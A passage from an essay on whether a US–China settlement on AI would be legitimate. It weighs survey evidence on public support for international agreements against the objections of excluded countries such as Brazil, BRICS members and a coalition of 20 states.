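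The preference for wide participation is some reason to bring powerful rivals into an AI agreement. But respondents in the experiment were not told how the countries had been persuaded to join. Voters who like a treaty with 160 members might like it less if they learned that two had joined only after threatening the others. The sample also came entirely from rich democracies, so the results reflect the views of people who would pay for a scheme, not those of the worst off.

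Equal payments to everyone seem popular in more places. Fabre (2023) found majority support in 20 countries for a scheme that would sell carbon emission permits and give every adult in the world an equal share of the proceeds, about $30 to $50 a month. Such results call for some caution. *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism* points out that support for climate policies can fall quickly once a survey spells out what they cost and who pays.

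Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg ran a survey experiment in four countries for *Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations* (2019). They found that people had more confidence in international organisations that made decisions fairly and in those that produced fair and effective results. This suggests that a successful peace deal negotiated by only a few governments could win some public trust, but would probably win more if others had taken part.

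Negotiators may misjudge how much the public trusts them. In *The Elite–Citizen Gap in International Organization Legitimacy* (2022), Dellmuth, Scholte, Tallberg and Soetkin Verhaegen compared surveys of leaders and the public in five countries and found that the leaders generally had more confidence in international organisations. A deal that seems acceptable to diplomats in Geneva might be much less acceptable to people in the countries they represent.

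### Objections to a settlement between Washington and Beijing

Several governments have complained about being left out. In June 2026 Celso Amorim, an adviser to Brazil's president, called Latin America and Europe bystanders in the AI race between the United States and China (Patrick 2026, *Latin America and Europe are bystanders in the US-China AI race*). He wanted developing countries to respond through BRICS, a group of eleven emerging economies, and described rare earths and data as matters of sovereignty. Brazil could withhold both, so his answer to exclusion was partly to gain leverage.

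The BRICS leaders' own declaration in September was milder. The Irish Times' *West fears AI may kill us all* quotes its call for wider access to AI as part of a "just, fair, equitable and prosperous future". ITWeb's *Balancing the AI revolution* reports that the leaders also wanted more inclusive participation in governing the technology. They did not object to an American-Chinese settlement itself, which is unsurprising because China belongs to BRICS.

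South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, went further at the same summit. *Ramaphosa Proposes BRICS Mechanism for Independent Scientific Evaluation of AI* reports that he wanted stronger safeguards, mandatory reporting of serious incidents, and investment in developing countries' own AI capacity. His proposal combines the two parts of a legitimate bargain, because countries that accept limits on a technology would also get the means to use it. However, his government had withdrawn its own draft AI policy in April after readers found invented academic references in it.

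Twenty-two leaders representing 20 countries and the European Union made the clearest demand for a wider agreement. They called for mandatory testing of frontier models and for the UN to consider a body that could verify compliance, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, but not the United States or China, which The Tribune complains have built "a private room for themselves".

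So far, talks between the United States and China have produced little that binds other countries. The Jakarta Post's *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own* (2026) notes that the September agreement set no shared standards or binding restraints. In The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), Gideon Rachman writes that the November summit in Shenzhen also produced no significant agreement. Two rivals do not need the world's permission to set up a warning channel. Other countries now complain mainly that they depend on American and Chinese systems and have little influence over how safe those systems are. Their complaint would be much stronger if the two powers later agreed on limits for everyone's AI training, because the two would then be ruling countries that had no say.

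Including everyone can also make agreement slow or impossible. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* notes that UN experts first met in 2004 to discuss how states should behave in cyberspace. They agreed on 11 voluntary norms only in 2015, and deadlocked two years later. The article concludes that norms are possible only when the main adversaries take part, and that AI changes too fast for a process that takes a decade and requires everyone's agreement. The two powers could settle urgent matters between themselves, such as how to report an accident, and leave any rule that binds others to a larger group.

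For now, weaker states gain some freedom from the rivalry between the United States and China. According to The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, the Chinese-led WAICO has grown to 37 members and the American-led Pax Silica to 26, and Kazakhstan has joined both. A country that can buy AI from either side can turn down bad terms from one, which makes its consent to the other more meaningful. If Washington and Beijing made peace by dividing the market, those countries would be safer from a race but less able to refuse bad terms.
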